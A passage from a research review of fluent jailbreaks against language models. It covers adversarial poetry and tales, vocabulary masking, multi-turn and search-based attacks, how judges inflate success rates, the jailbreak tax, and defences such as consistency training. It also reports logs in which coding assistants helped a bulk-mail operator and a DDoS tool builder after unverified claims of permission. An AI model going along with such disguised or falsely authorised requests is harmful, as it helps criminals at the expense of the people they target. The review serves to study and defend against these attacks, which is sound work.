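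| Alibaba (Qwen) | 6.3% | 62.2% | 80% | 91.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | 75% | 77.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 70% | 91.2% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 40% | 52.5% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 26% | 50.0% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 30% | 47.5% |

The word "universal" in the poetry paper's title is too strong. Converting the prompts to verse raised the rate of harmful replies by only 3 percentage points for Anthropic's models and 7 for OpenAI's, compared with at least 23 for every other provider's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer harmful replies to the poems (0.6%) than to the prose (2.3%). Perhaps the two companies trained their models on more varied styles, or separate filters stopped some of the poems. The tests used each service as its provider offered it, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

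OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did much worse on the tales than on either set of poems. The analysis task could explain the difference, but the tales also contained different requests.

### Are larger models weaker?

Bisconti and colleagues describe a "scale paradox" in which smaller models refuse harmful poems more reliably than larger ones from the same provider. Their main example is the GPT-5 family. On the 20 hand-written poems, the smallest model, GPT-5 nano, never failed, while GPT-5 mini failed once and GPT-5 twice. The 1,200 converted poems are better evidence, and the models ranked in the same order, with failure rates of 1.5%, 3.7% and 6.1%.

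They suggest that a small model may be unable to work out the request in a poem, or may refuse when a prompt confuses it. The first idea resembles Wei and colleagues' finding that only models able to read Base64 were vulnerable to prompts encoded in it.

But other model families in the same study do not fit the pattern. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b gave harmful replies to 23.3% of the converted poems, and the larger gpt-oss-120b to 8.9%. Qwen3 32B did worse than the larger Qwen3 Max, and the three Gemini 2.5 models were within two percentage points of one another. With the tales, small models failed 66.4% of the time, medium ones 72.3% and large ones 71.8%.

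*Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025), an independent study of tone, found the opposite trend. It rewrote harmful requests in 11 tones, such as fearful, curious or flattering, and tested them on 16 models. In the Qwen2.5 family, success on HarmBench requests fell from 74% on the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 7% on the largest (72 billion). Some of that difference is unrelated to tone, since the smallest model complied with 35.5% of the plain requests and the largest with 1.5%. The 74% and 7% rates seem to count a request as a success if any of the 11 tones worked, because no single tone averaged above 14% on HarmBench.

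Size therefore looks like a poor predictor of how a model handles unusual style. The differences between providers are much larger and more consistent.

### Newer models and company responses

No outside group seems to have repeated the poetry study. The largest follow-up, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), comes from the same lab. It tested 31 models on AILuminate prompts rewritten in five literary and scholarly styles, including tales but not poems. The original prompts succeeded 3.8% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%, with style averages from 37% to 65%.

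Success rates again differed widely between providers. The rewritten prompts succeeded on 9% of attempts with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 16% with Claude Opus 4.6, 30% with GPT-5.4 and 73% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates may be somewhat too high because Galisai and colleagues told their judges to mark uncertain cases as unsafe. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, and nobody appears to have published comparable results for the newer ones.

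Google DeepMind responded to the poetry study by pointing to its layered approach to safety, according to eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*. In May 2026, an Anthropic spokeswoman quoted in The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* similarly described several layers of protection, including model training and separate guardrails, and said that getting past one does not get past the others. This is a fair point about deployed services, but it does not explain why the model's own refusals fail. The layered approach also does not protect open-weight models that people run themselves.

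### One cause or two

Bisconti and colleagues attribute the success of poems mainly to mismatched generalisation, because a poem still makes a harmful request but in a style that safety training did not cover. They say tales also involve competing objectives, because a tale combines an unfamiliar style with an analysis task that looks legitimate.

They concede that both causes probably operate in both attacks. That seems right, since a model has to interpret a poem before answering it. But this also makes the theory hard to test, because almost any result would fit some mixture of the two causes.

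They propose comparing a model's attention patterns when it answers poems, tales and plain requests with the same intent. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. Different patterns would show that style changes how the model processes a request, but not which cause is responsible, because either cause would produce a difference.

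Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, carried out part of this plan with poems on one open model, Qwen3-14B. The share of harmful replies rose from 10.4% for requests in prose to 46.9% for requests in verse. The researchers summarised the model's attention over the first 50 tokens of each reply as 72 numbers, then trained simple classifiers on them. One classifier distinguished poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Others predicted whether a reply would be harmful with only about 66% accuracy, compared with roughly 50% for guessing.

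The researchers conclude that the model recognises poetry but that this has little to do with whether it detects harm. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, and the classifier relied heavily on punctuation, so it may have told the two apart without the model having anything like a "poetic mode". The safety classifiers may have done badly because the 72 numbers average away too much detail, or because refusal depends on other parts of the network, as the researchers acknowledge. They suggest testing this more directly by looking for an internal direction that represents poetic style, weakening it and seeing whether the poems stop working.

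### Rhyme, metaphor or missing words

Federico Pierucci, a co-author of the poetry study, said in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (December 2025) that the team did not yet know whether verse, rhyme or metaphor was responsible. Sorokoletova and colleagues tried to find out by adding and removing poetic devices in 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts. Removing rhyme led to refusals for five of the 30 poems that had succeeded, and adding rhyme to the prose led to harmful replies for seven of the 30 prompts that had been refused.

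In all seven cases, however, the cause was word choice rather than rhyme. To make the lines rhyme, the researchers had replaced incriminating words with milder synonyms. When they moved the harmful terms from the prose into the poems, the safety of the replies changed consistently. Swapping more neutral words did not have this effect.

They conclude that the attack works through a combination of irregularities, including the loss of harmful vocabulary, rather than through any single device. But their results point more specifically to vocabulary. Golchin and Wetter also raised success rates sharply by removing incriminating language, without writing any verse. Still, 30 pairs on one model is a small test.

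The conversion method raises the same issue. The instructions that Sorokoletova and colleagues print for converting the AILuminate prompts tell the rewriting model to mask the original request. If the lab used similar instructions in 2025, the converted poems differed from the prose prompts in how well they hid the request as well as in style, though the poetry paper describes the change as one of style only.

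A smaller result from the same paper suggests that verse does not always help. On 20 matched pairs labelled by hand, Qwen3-14B gave harmful replies to seven of the poems and six of the prose versions. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a sizeable effect, but they show why a high success rate for hand-written poems means little without a prose comparison.

### Hidden intent and distraction

Metaphor might work by hiding the attacker's intent until the model has started to reply. The model must interpret the request correctly at some point to give a useful harmful answer. But refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that works out the meaning while writing may already have begun to comply. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

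Some evidence from the tales fits the idea of hidden intent. Bisconti and colleagues note that even the models that refused rarely pointed out the harmful content. These models usually declined the analysis in general terms or gave a minimal reply, which suggests caution about an odd prompt more than recognition of the harm. However, Sorokoletova and colleagues give an example in which adding or removing purely figurative passages did not affect the safety of the reply, so metaphor may matter mainly because it replaces incriminating words.

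The other rival explanation is that interpreting a difficult text distracts the model from the question of harm. The converted poems worked without an explicit analysis task, so a jailbreak does not require one. Galisai and colleagues tested five styles, but every prompt combined an unusual style with an interpretive task, so their results do not help show whether distraction matters. In the attention experiment, the model's attention to the harmful part of the prompt was the most useful feature for predicting whether a reply would be safe. This hints that distraction may play some part, but the predictions were poor overall.

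### What a controlled experiment would vary

A better experiment would vary the form, vocabulary and task independently while keeping the harmful request the same. With two versions of each, every request would appear in eight prompts.

| Suspected cause | Success should rise when |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar form | Verse replaces prose and the incriminating words stay |
| Missing vocabulary | Neutral words replace incriminating ones, even in prose |
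| Competing task | The prompt asks for interpretation, in verse or in prose |

The prompts would need to be of similar length, because the poems tested so far were much longer than the prose. Queiroz suggests that novelty or complexity, rather than poetry, could explain the effect, so the experiment should also include prose that is as novel and complex as the poems. Researchers could test whether metaphor hides intent by separately asking the model what each prompt requests and whether the request is harmful. If the model answers both questions correctly but still complies with a harmful request, it detected the harm but failed to refuse.

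*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for the other controls, although it does not cover poems. Zhou, Yao and colleagues rewrote each of 370 harmful requests in four ways: as a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. They gave the same prompts to five models. A judge from a different company compared each reply with the original request and checked that the new wording kept the request's intent.

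No version was consistently more dangerous than plain English. Only six of 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant change in the rate of harmful replies, and most of those changes were decreases. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful replies to 14.9% of plain requests and to between 6.5% and 14.3% of requests in each of the four new versions. In the poetry study, converting requests into poems had raised the same model's rate from 10.2% to 66.7%. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the contrast suggests that unfamiliar wording alone does not explain the poems' effect.

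Individual requests were less stable than the averages. Between 5% and 13% of requests, depending on the model, got a safe reply in plain English but a harmful one in at least one other version. To check whether this was random variation, Zhou and colleagues sent each plain request five times to two of the models. None of the 370 requests went from a safe reply to a harmful one on either model.

They also reworded 250 harmless prompts, and between 6% and 18% of these went from being answered to being refused in at least one version. Unfamiliar wording therefore seems to make refusal less reliable for both harmful and harmless prompts. No one seems to have run the same control with harmless poems, which would show whether verse makes a model less likely to refuse or only makes its refusals more erratic.

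## How the cases differ and what their success rates measure

The seven main attacks covered so far all use readable text, but they change different parts of a request and require different kinds of access.

| Attack | What shifts | Optimisation | Access | Turns | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReG-QA | Wording and details of the question | None | Black-box | One | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and several open models |
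| ActorBreaker | Topic | None, but the questions adapt to the replies | Black-box | Up to five | Six, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Semantic coherence inducement | Format | A search that stops when a judge accepts a reply | Token probabilities and control of the raw input | One | 23 open models |
| Semantic Representation Attack | Wording, through a short addition | A search for any reply with the harmful meaning | Output probabilities | One | 26 open models, with transfer tests on closed ones |
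| Greedy Coordinate Diffusion | Wording | A search for one fixed opening | Output probabilities | One | Four open models |
| Adversarial poetry | Style, and probably vocabulary | None | Black-box | One | 25, open and closed |
| Adversarial tales | Style and task | None | Black-box | One | 26, open and closed |

The papers on five of these attacks attribute their results to gaps in what safety training covers. Semantic Representation Attack and Greedy Coordinate Diffusion don't need that explanation, because a search exploits whatever weakness it finds. Only those two and semantic coherence inducement need more than an ordinary chat window.

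### Three meanings of coherence

In the three attacks that use a search, text counts as coherent if a language model assigns it high probability. Turbal and colleagues compute a prompt's perplexity with the target model itself, and their full objective also rewards prompts that a guard model classifies as safe. A prompt can therefore score well on both measures regardless of how coherent a human reader would find it.

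ReG-QA and ActorBreaker aim for natural content, meaning questions that someone might ask for ordinary reasons. In one respect, this is stricter than requiring fluency, because it rules out prompts that are fluent but contrived, such as a poem that hides a request for a weapon.

The third meaning is that the prompt preserves the intent of the original request. Turbal and colleagues call this "semantic adherence" and treat it separately from coherence. Semantic Representation Attack does this by leaving the original request in the prompt, whereas answering one of ReG-QA's questions can require less information than answering the seed question.

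Perplexity is easy to compute, which may be why researchers so often use it as a proxy for natural content and preserved intent. There is no agreed test for natural content, and to check whether an attack preserved the intent, someone has to compare the reply with the original request.

### Why the rates do not form a ranking

The reported success rates are 99.7% for Semantic Representation Attack, 98% for semantic coherence inducement, 89% for ReG-QA on GPT-4o, and 43% for the converted poems. These rates are weak evidence of which attack is strongest, because the researchers counted successes differently.

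| Attack | Test requests | Judge | Attempts allowed per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReG-QA | 100 from JailbreakBench | GPT-4o-mini | About 1,000 questions |
| ActorBreaker | HarmBench requests | GPT-4o, top score only | Three conversations |
| Semantic coherence inducement | 300 from HarmBench | HarmBench's classifier | Undisclosed |
| Semantic Representation Attack | 300 from HarmBench | HarmBench's classifier, which also helped to end the search | As many as the search budget allows |
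| Greedy Coordinate Diffusion | 48 from JailbreakBench | HarmBench's classifier | One final prompt, chosen from several |
| Adversarial poetry | 20 poems and 1,200 converted prompts | Majority of three open models | One |

The number of attempts alone can produce a large difference in success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison on Llama 2 13B in which a method called Generation Exploitation scored 89% with 392 sampled replies per request, while GCG scored 31% with one. They then sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, with no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, the judge rated at least one reply as harmful. In an earlier evaluation with a similar judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model.

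That 83% is inflated, because many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. The comparison still shows that an attack with many attempts needs a control in which the plain request is tried just as many times. The ReG-QA study came close to such a control by asking GPT-4o each seed question 100 times.

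The effect of temperature on the success rate depends on the number of attempts. In the experiments on Llama 2, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at most settings, while the rate for at least one success in 49 replies rose with the temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of getting a harmful reply, and many of these succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

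Changing the attempt limit can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 AdvBench requests. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 32% for DeepInception, which uses a fictional scenario. With both attacks limited to five replies per request, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. The new limit also reduced the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

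Variants of one attack can differ as well. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose a measure of how unrepresentative the best variant is:

(best rate − mean rate) / best rate

A value near 0 means that all variants do about equally well, and a value near 1 means that only one works. The five literary and scholarly styles in the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* averaged about 55% and the best reached 65%, which gives a value of about 0.15, so the best style was fairly representative. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal also recommend reporting the share of requests on which at least one variant works, since different variants may succeed on different requests.

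The test sets differ in variety and difficulty. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520, so an attack that works on that topic scores 24 successes. The target models also come from different generations, and the same attack can do much worse on a newer model, as Semantic Representation Attack did on GPT-5.

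### How accurate the judges are

Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT because many attacks with high reported success seemed to produce worthless replies. One published attack, which translated requests into Scots Gaelic, had a reported success rate of 43% on GPT-4. When they tried to reproduce it, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

StrongREJECT consists of 313 requests with checkable answers and a judge that scores each reply by

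(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the reply is on five-point scales, then converts each rating to a number between 0 and 1. A refusal and an incoherent answer both score zero.

To test the judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies to plain requests or to one of 17 jailbreaks. They used the median human rating as the correct score. The table shows how far each judge's average score was above or below the human average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 the exact reverse.

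| Judge | Average error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 harmfulness score | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, prompted model | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned model | −0.02 | 0.90 |

String matching ranked the jailbreaks partly in reverse. Attacks that confuse a model score well because its replies rarely contain the usual refusal phrases. In an extreme case reported by Nguyen and colleagues, translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time by string matching but 2.7% of the time according to a model that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. Of the 50 Vicuna replies they reviewed, 31 just translated the request back into English.

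Which judge was stricter in that study depended on the attack. A fine-tuned classifier gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7%, far higher than the StrongREJECT-style judge did, but gave DeepInception 0%, compared with 37.3% from the other judge. Nguyen and colleagues did not check either judge against systematic human labels, so the disagreement does not show which was right.

HarmBench's classifier matters most because three of the seven attacks depend on it. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared it with human labels on 596 replies. The classifier flagged 97% of the harmful replies, but only 84% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 52 of the 326 harmless replies, or 16%. If such errors were independent, a search that produced five harmless replies would have a 58% chance of at least one false success.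 The real figure is probably much lower, since most failed attempts end in plain refusals, which are easy to classify.

Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful. This would reduce a reported 100% to about 84%. The correction is better than none, but precision depends on the replies being judged, and it can be far lower when an attack produces thousands of replies and keeps whichever one the judge flags.

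Three small general-purpose models, prompted to act as judges, made the opposite error, missing between 35% and 94% of the harmful replies. When Gao put a sentence of refusal in front of the same harmful text, they reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. HarmBench's classifier almost never reversed its correct verdicts. Larger judges may do better, and Gao did not tune the instructions.

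In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about judges in general. They ran five attack methods, one of which just repeated the plain request, on four open models. People then labelled 6,642 replies that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged. On a balanced sample of these replies, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, four other judges, including HarmBench's, averaged 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures).

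Schwinn and colleagues excluded every reply that the StrongREJECT judge had labeled safe, which removed most of the easy cases, so this result does not mean that judges guess at random on ordinary replies. But attack studies count the replies that a judge has flagged, so errors among those replies inflate success rates. The paper's figures for the share of flagged replies that were truly harmful conflict. Its raw counts imply 22%, but the percentage printed beside them is 78%. In one comparison, a method that samples up to 10,000 replies per request had the highest success rate before correction for precision and the lowest afterwards.

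The two studies also asked people to judge different things. Souly and colleagues asked whether a reply would help an attacker. Schwinn and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions would not work.

Using several judges does not necessarily help. For some requests, the four judges in Schwinn and colleagues' study agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels. This weakens the case for majority votes like those in the poetry study, although people also labelled some of that study's replies.

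Even a judge with constant accuracy can make two equally safe models look different. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless ones it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In their example, an attack truly succeeds 50% of the time on both models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On one model, the judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 30% of harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the other, it flags 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. Such differences occur with real models too. For example, two common judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of answering safely for compliance.

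### The jailbreak tax

A harmful-looking reply may still be wrong. This is hard to check on real attack topics because it takes expert knowledge, and people outside the developer usually can't see how well the same model would answer without safety training. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse questions, most of them harmless, whose answers were already known.

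The tests used mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. In some tests, a system prompt told the model to refuse the topic, and in others the model was fine-tuned to refuse it. A third method relied on the model's own safety training, using school mathematics problems that a language model had reworded to mention crimes or weapons without changing the calculation. Control versions about unicorns and other unusual but innocent subjects were used to check that strange wording alone did not make the answers wrong.

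They then applied eight jailbreaks and measured

tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / baseline accuracy

The accuracy after the jailbreak covers only questions the model answered, so refusals do not raise the jailbreak tax. A tax of zero means the jailbroken model answers as accurately as it did before the researchers made it refuse.

On Llama 3.1 70B, PAIR had a tax of 91% on school mathematics, which means accuracy fell from 93.9% to about 8%. The largest drop across all the tests was 92%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with example answers, reduced accuracy only slightly but succeeded on less than 20% of the biosecurity questions. An instruction cancelling the ban restored the model's answers with no loss of accuracy, so the refusal training itself had not damaged the model.

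Jailbreaks reduced accuracy less when the model had real safety training. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of the reworded problems, and the largest drop in accuracy for any attack was 26%. This result is probably the better guide to a deployed model, though it comes from one model and one kind of task. The drop was not consistently smaller for larger models or easier problems.

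Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between an attack's success rate and its tax. Souly and colleagues had earlier found that the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to reduce the quality of the answers most. They tested 37 jailbreaks on requests sent to Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed, and on harmless general-knowledge questions sent to GPT-4o. Their set included many unusual encodings, which could explain why the two studies' results differ.

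PAIR was among the most effective attacks by StrongREJECT score in one study but had the highest jailbreak tax in mathematics in the other. These results can both be true because StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific, convincing replies without checking whether they are correct, so a wrong solution can still score well.

An attack that gets answers to 98% of requests but has a tax of 91% gives correct answers only about 9% as often as an unrestricted model would. Nobody seems to have measured the tax for any of the seven attacks, so their value to an attacker could be close to what the headline rates suggest or far below it.

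The methods probably differ in how much they reduce the usefulness of a model's answers. ReG-QA and ActorBreaker ask plain questions, which should not make a model less competent, but the answers may serve a milder purpose than the original request. PAIR's high jailbreak tax in mathematics may partly reflect a similar loss, because its ordinary version was free to change the question. Nikolić and colleagues told only TAP and a second version of PAIR to leave the question unchanged. A poem could reduce accuracy somewhat because the model has to interpret it first. Semantic coherence inducement seems the most likely to make answers less useful, since leaving the chat format often makes replies incoherent.

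### From small open models to current systems

Two of the seven attacks have results only on open models, and a third has results mostly on them. Open models are easier to test, but they lack much of the protection around a hosted service. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) put open-weight models at about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

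Hosted models have also become harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The testers still found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. Davies reports only a weak correlation between a model's general capability and its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097) and attributes the improvement to deliberate work on safeguards.

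That work concentrates on a few dangers. According to Davies, a jailbreak of one model took about five hours for requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content. HarmBench and JailbreakBench cover many subjects, such as disinformation, that are outside the heavily protected areas. Results from small open models may carry over better to those subjects than to requests about biological weapons.

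Resistance to jailbreaks varies just as much between providers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested whether jailbreaks could get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had also resisted the converted poems better than Google's and xAI's, but four models are too few to confirm a pattern.

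Much of this protection may come from outside the model. OpenAI reports that in its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests, while its successor GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. Yet Sol was one of the two models that withstood the jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests. The tests differed, but a likely reason is that OpenAI had strengthened the classifiers around Sol.

OpenAI also says that Astra resists jailbreaks better over longer exchanges, which is relevant to attacks like ActorBreaker. These results come from OpenAI's own tests and do not show how Astra would handle any of the seven attacks.

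Strong safeguards have also failed soon after release. CybersecAsia, a trade publication, reports that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within hours of testing, and that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic then updated a classifier and said the new version blocked that exploit in more than 99% of cases.

Nobody seems to have published a test of the seven attacks on the leading models of late 2026, so their success rates on those models are unknown. The rates on small open models are a poor estimate of them, especially for biological and cyber requests to the best-protected services. The underlying weakness probably remains. The robot study, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, found that refusals fell sharply when only the interface changed.

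### What attackers' own logs contain

In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs from machines on which hackers had run Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. The hackers had accidentally exposed the material online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Most of the time, the user claimed to have permission and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Users often made unverified claims that they owned the equipment, or that the work was part of a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws.

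In one case, a bulk-mail operator was sending "account update" messages to tens of millions of addresses. The assistant objected that many recipients might have no account. When the operator claimed that the recipients were former users of his site, the assistant withdrew its objection and offered an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies. In another case, a man who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions was building a tool to flood websites with traffic. He said he was testing his own network. The assistant resisted more as his purpose became clear, but it had already delivered the basic tool.

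A few methods resembled those in the research literature. Some users split a project into parts across several sessions and files, so that no single part revealed the purpose. One group built a platform that described its tasks with neutral verbs, which fits the evidence that refusal depends partly on incriminating vocabulary. Another user switched to an uncensored model after the first one refused.

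The logs are good evidence that simple methods can work, but a poor basis for estimating how often they do. Hackers who expose their logs may be less careful than others, and more skilled attackers may use different methods. The logs also concern hacking and online fraud, whereas requests for help with weapons might meet much stronger safeguards.

A false claim of permission is also a different problem from a coverage gap. Professional security testers make the same claim truthfully and ask for much the same help. According to Cisco Talos, the central challenge for safeguards is supporting this work without helping criminals. More safety examples cannot teach a model to tell an honest user from a criminal when both send identical text.

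## Defences that aim at intent rather than wording

Most fluent jailbreaks are easier to detect than false claims of permission, because the request or the reply contains something harmful. Perplexity filters and SmoothLLM often miss this harmful content because they depend on the text being odd or easily broken by small changes, and readable prose is neither.

Looking for suspicious words is not much better. Luo and Gowda (2026) note in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* that paraphrasing can defeat prompt filters. They also trained detectors on the words in small models' replies. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a detector trained on one Qwen model scored 0.95 on another Qwen model but 0.52 on Gemma. The detectors also responded partly to a reply's topic rather than its harmfulness, so they would tend to flag harmless replies on sensitive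 subjects. The scores are approximate because simple automatic rules supplied the labels.

### Counting wrongly refused requests

A model that refuses everything is immune to jailbreaks, so a low attack success rate means little without a measure of over-refusal. The usual test is XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. Researchers typically count refusals by searching the replies for stock refusal phrases.

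XSTest prompts are designed to be harder than ordinary ones, so refusal rates on XSTest are not comparable with those on real traffic. A model that refuses 20% of XSTest prompts may refuse a far smaller share of the questions people normally ask.

There is also a general reason to distrust good results, which is that defences often look strong until attackers adapt to them.

### More examples

The most direct way to close a coverage gap is to add the missing kinds of prompts to the safety data. This should help with any shift that developers can identify and collect examples of, such as past-tense questions or a missing chat template. The protection generalised well beyond the added examples for past-tense questions, but poorly for unfinished prompts.

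A related approach adds training examples in which the model starts a harmful reply and then refuses, so that refusal no longer depends on the first few tokens. Coalson and Hong (2026) tested it as a baseline in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. On Llama 3 8B, it cut the average success rate of six attacks from 10.9% to 2.2%, but the model then answered only 26% of XSTest prompts, down from 98%. On Gemma 2 9B, the model still answered every XSTest prompt, but attack success fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%.

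Adding training examples may never cover every jailbreak, because prompts can combine variations in style, language, format and topic. Ten options for each would give 10,000 combinations. Refusal generalises to some combinations that were not in training, but nobody can tell in advance which combinations will get past it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) adds that a model trained on labelled examples has to infer the underlying rules from them, which uses data inefficiently and leaves poorly placed boundaries between what it answers and what it refuses.

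Fixed datasets also go out of date. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, note that the developer's rules may change, so that old examples teach the wrong policy, or the examples may come from a weaker model and make a newer one worse. Their evidence for the second problem was mixed. In their jailbreak tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on one set of harmless prompts when trained on replies from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash than when trained on its own replies.

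### Answering a disguised request like the plain one

A model often refuses a plain request but complies with a disguised version of it. Consistency training uses the model's own reply to the plain request as the training target for the disguised one, so nobody has to write the correct answer.

Irpan and colleagues compared two ways to train a model to treat a disguised request like the plain one. In the first, the model answers the plain request and then learns to give the same answer to the disguised one. The second doesn't use the reply. It trains the model's internal activations on the disguised prompt to resemble those on the plain prompt, over the closing text that the two prompts share. The training data came from HarmBench requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered in disguise, which left only 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

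On Gemini 2.5 Flash, matching replies cut attack success on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two test sets, attack success was 5.7% after matching replies and 38.1% after matching activations. However, matching activations led to less over-refusal: the model answered 88.3% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 75.5% after matching replies. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding ordinary examples of harmless prompts would reduce over-refusal, but they left those out to compare the methods on their own.

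Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), at New York University, changed which replies the model learns from. Their *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* argues that a model trained on a fixed set of replies tends to memorise their surface form. In their method, the model writes a new reply to the disguised prompt at every training step, and a frozen copy of the original model scores that reply as if it answered the plain prompt.

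The copy is called the teacher and the model in training the student. For each token yₜ of the student's reply, the method computes

δₜ = log p_student(yₜ | x̃, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the plain request and x̃ the disguised one. Training pushes the average of this difference down. Averaged over the student's own replies, the difference is a KL divergence.

Suppose the student starts to comply and gives its first word a probability of 0.6. The teacher, which sees only the plain request, gives that word 0.001. The difference in log probability is about 6.4, and training makes the word less likely. If the student instead starts a refusal with a word it gives 0.4 and the teacher gives 0.95, the difference is about −0.9, and training makes the word more likely. The student is corrected on the replies it tends to write, including its mistakes, whereas a fixed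 set of good replies contains no examples of recovering from a bad start.

For the jailbreak experiments, Han and colleagues trained three small open models on 100 HarmBench requests and PAIR rewrites of those requests. They tested the models on 100 other requests, first with ready-made PAIR prompts and then with an attacker that adapted to each defended model.

| Model | Ready-made prompts, no defence | Fixed replies | On-policy | Adapted attacker, fixed replies | Adapted attacker, on-policy |
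|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 32% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38% | 4% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 0% | 1% | About equal to on-policy | Near 0% |

The adapted attacker succeeded 97% of the time on undefended models, so the protection is impressive for such a small training set. The advantage over fixed replies is less certain because the paper gives three conflicting figures for the adapted attacker's average success against the fixed-reply method: 5% in the results, 13% by implication in the abstract and 87% in the introduction. Only the 5% figure fits the results for individual models, and the 87% figure looks like a defence rate printed as an attack rate.

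The two methods differed in more than the source of the replies. In the jailbreak experiments, the fixed-reply method learned from one reply per prompt, while the on-policy method learned from three or eight. The fixed-reply method also used a learning rate ten times as high, so it changed the weights in larger steps. This could explain some of the damage it did to gpt-oss-20b, whose scores on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions all fell below 10%. The model kept much more of its ability with on-policy training.

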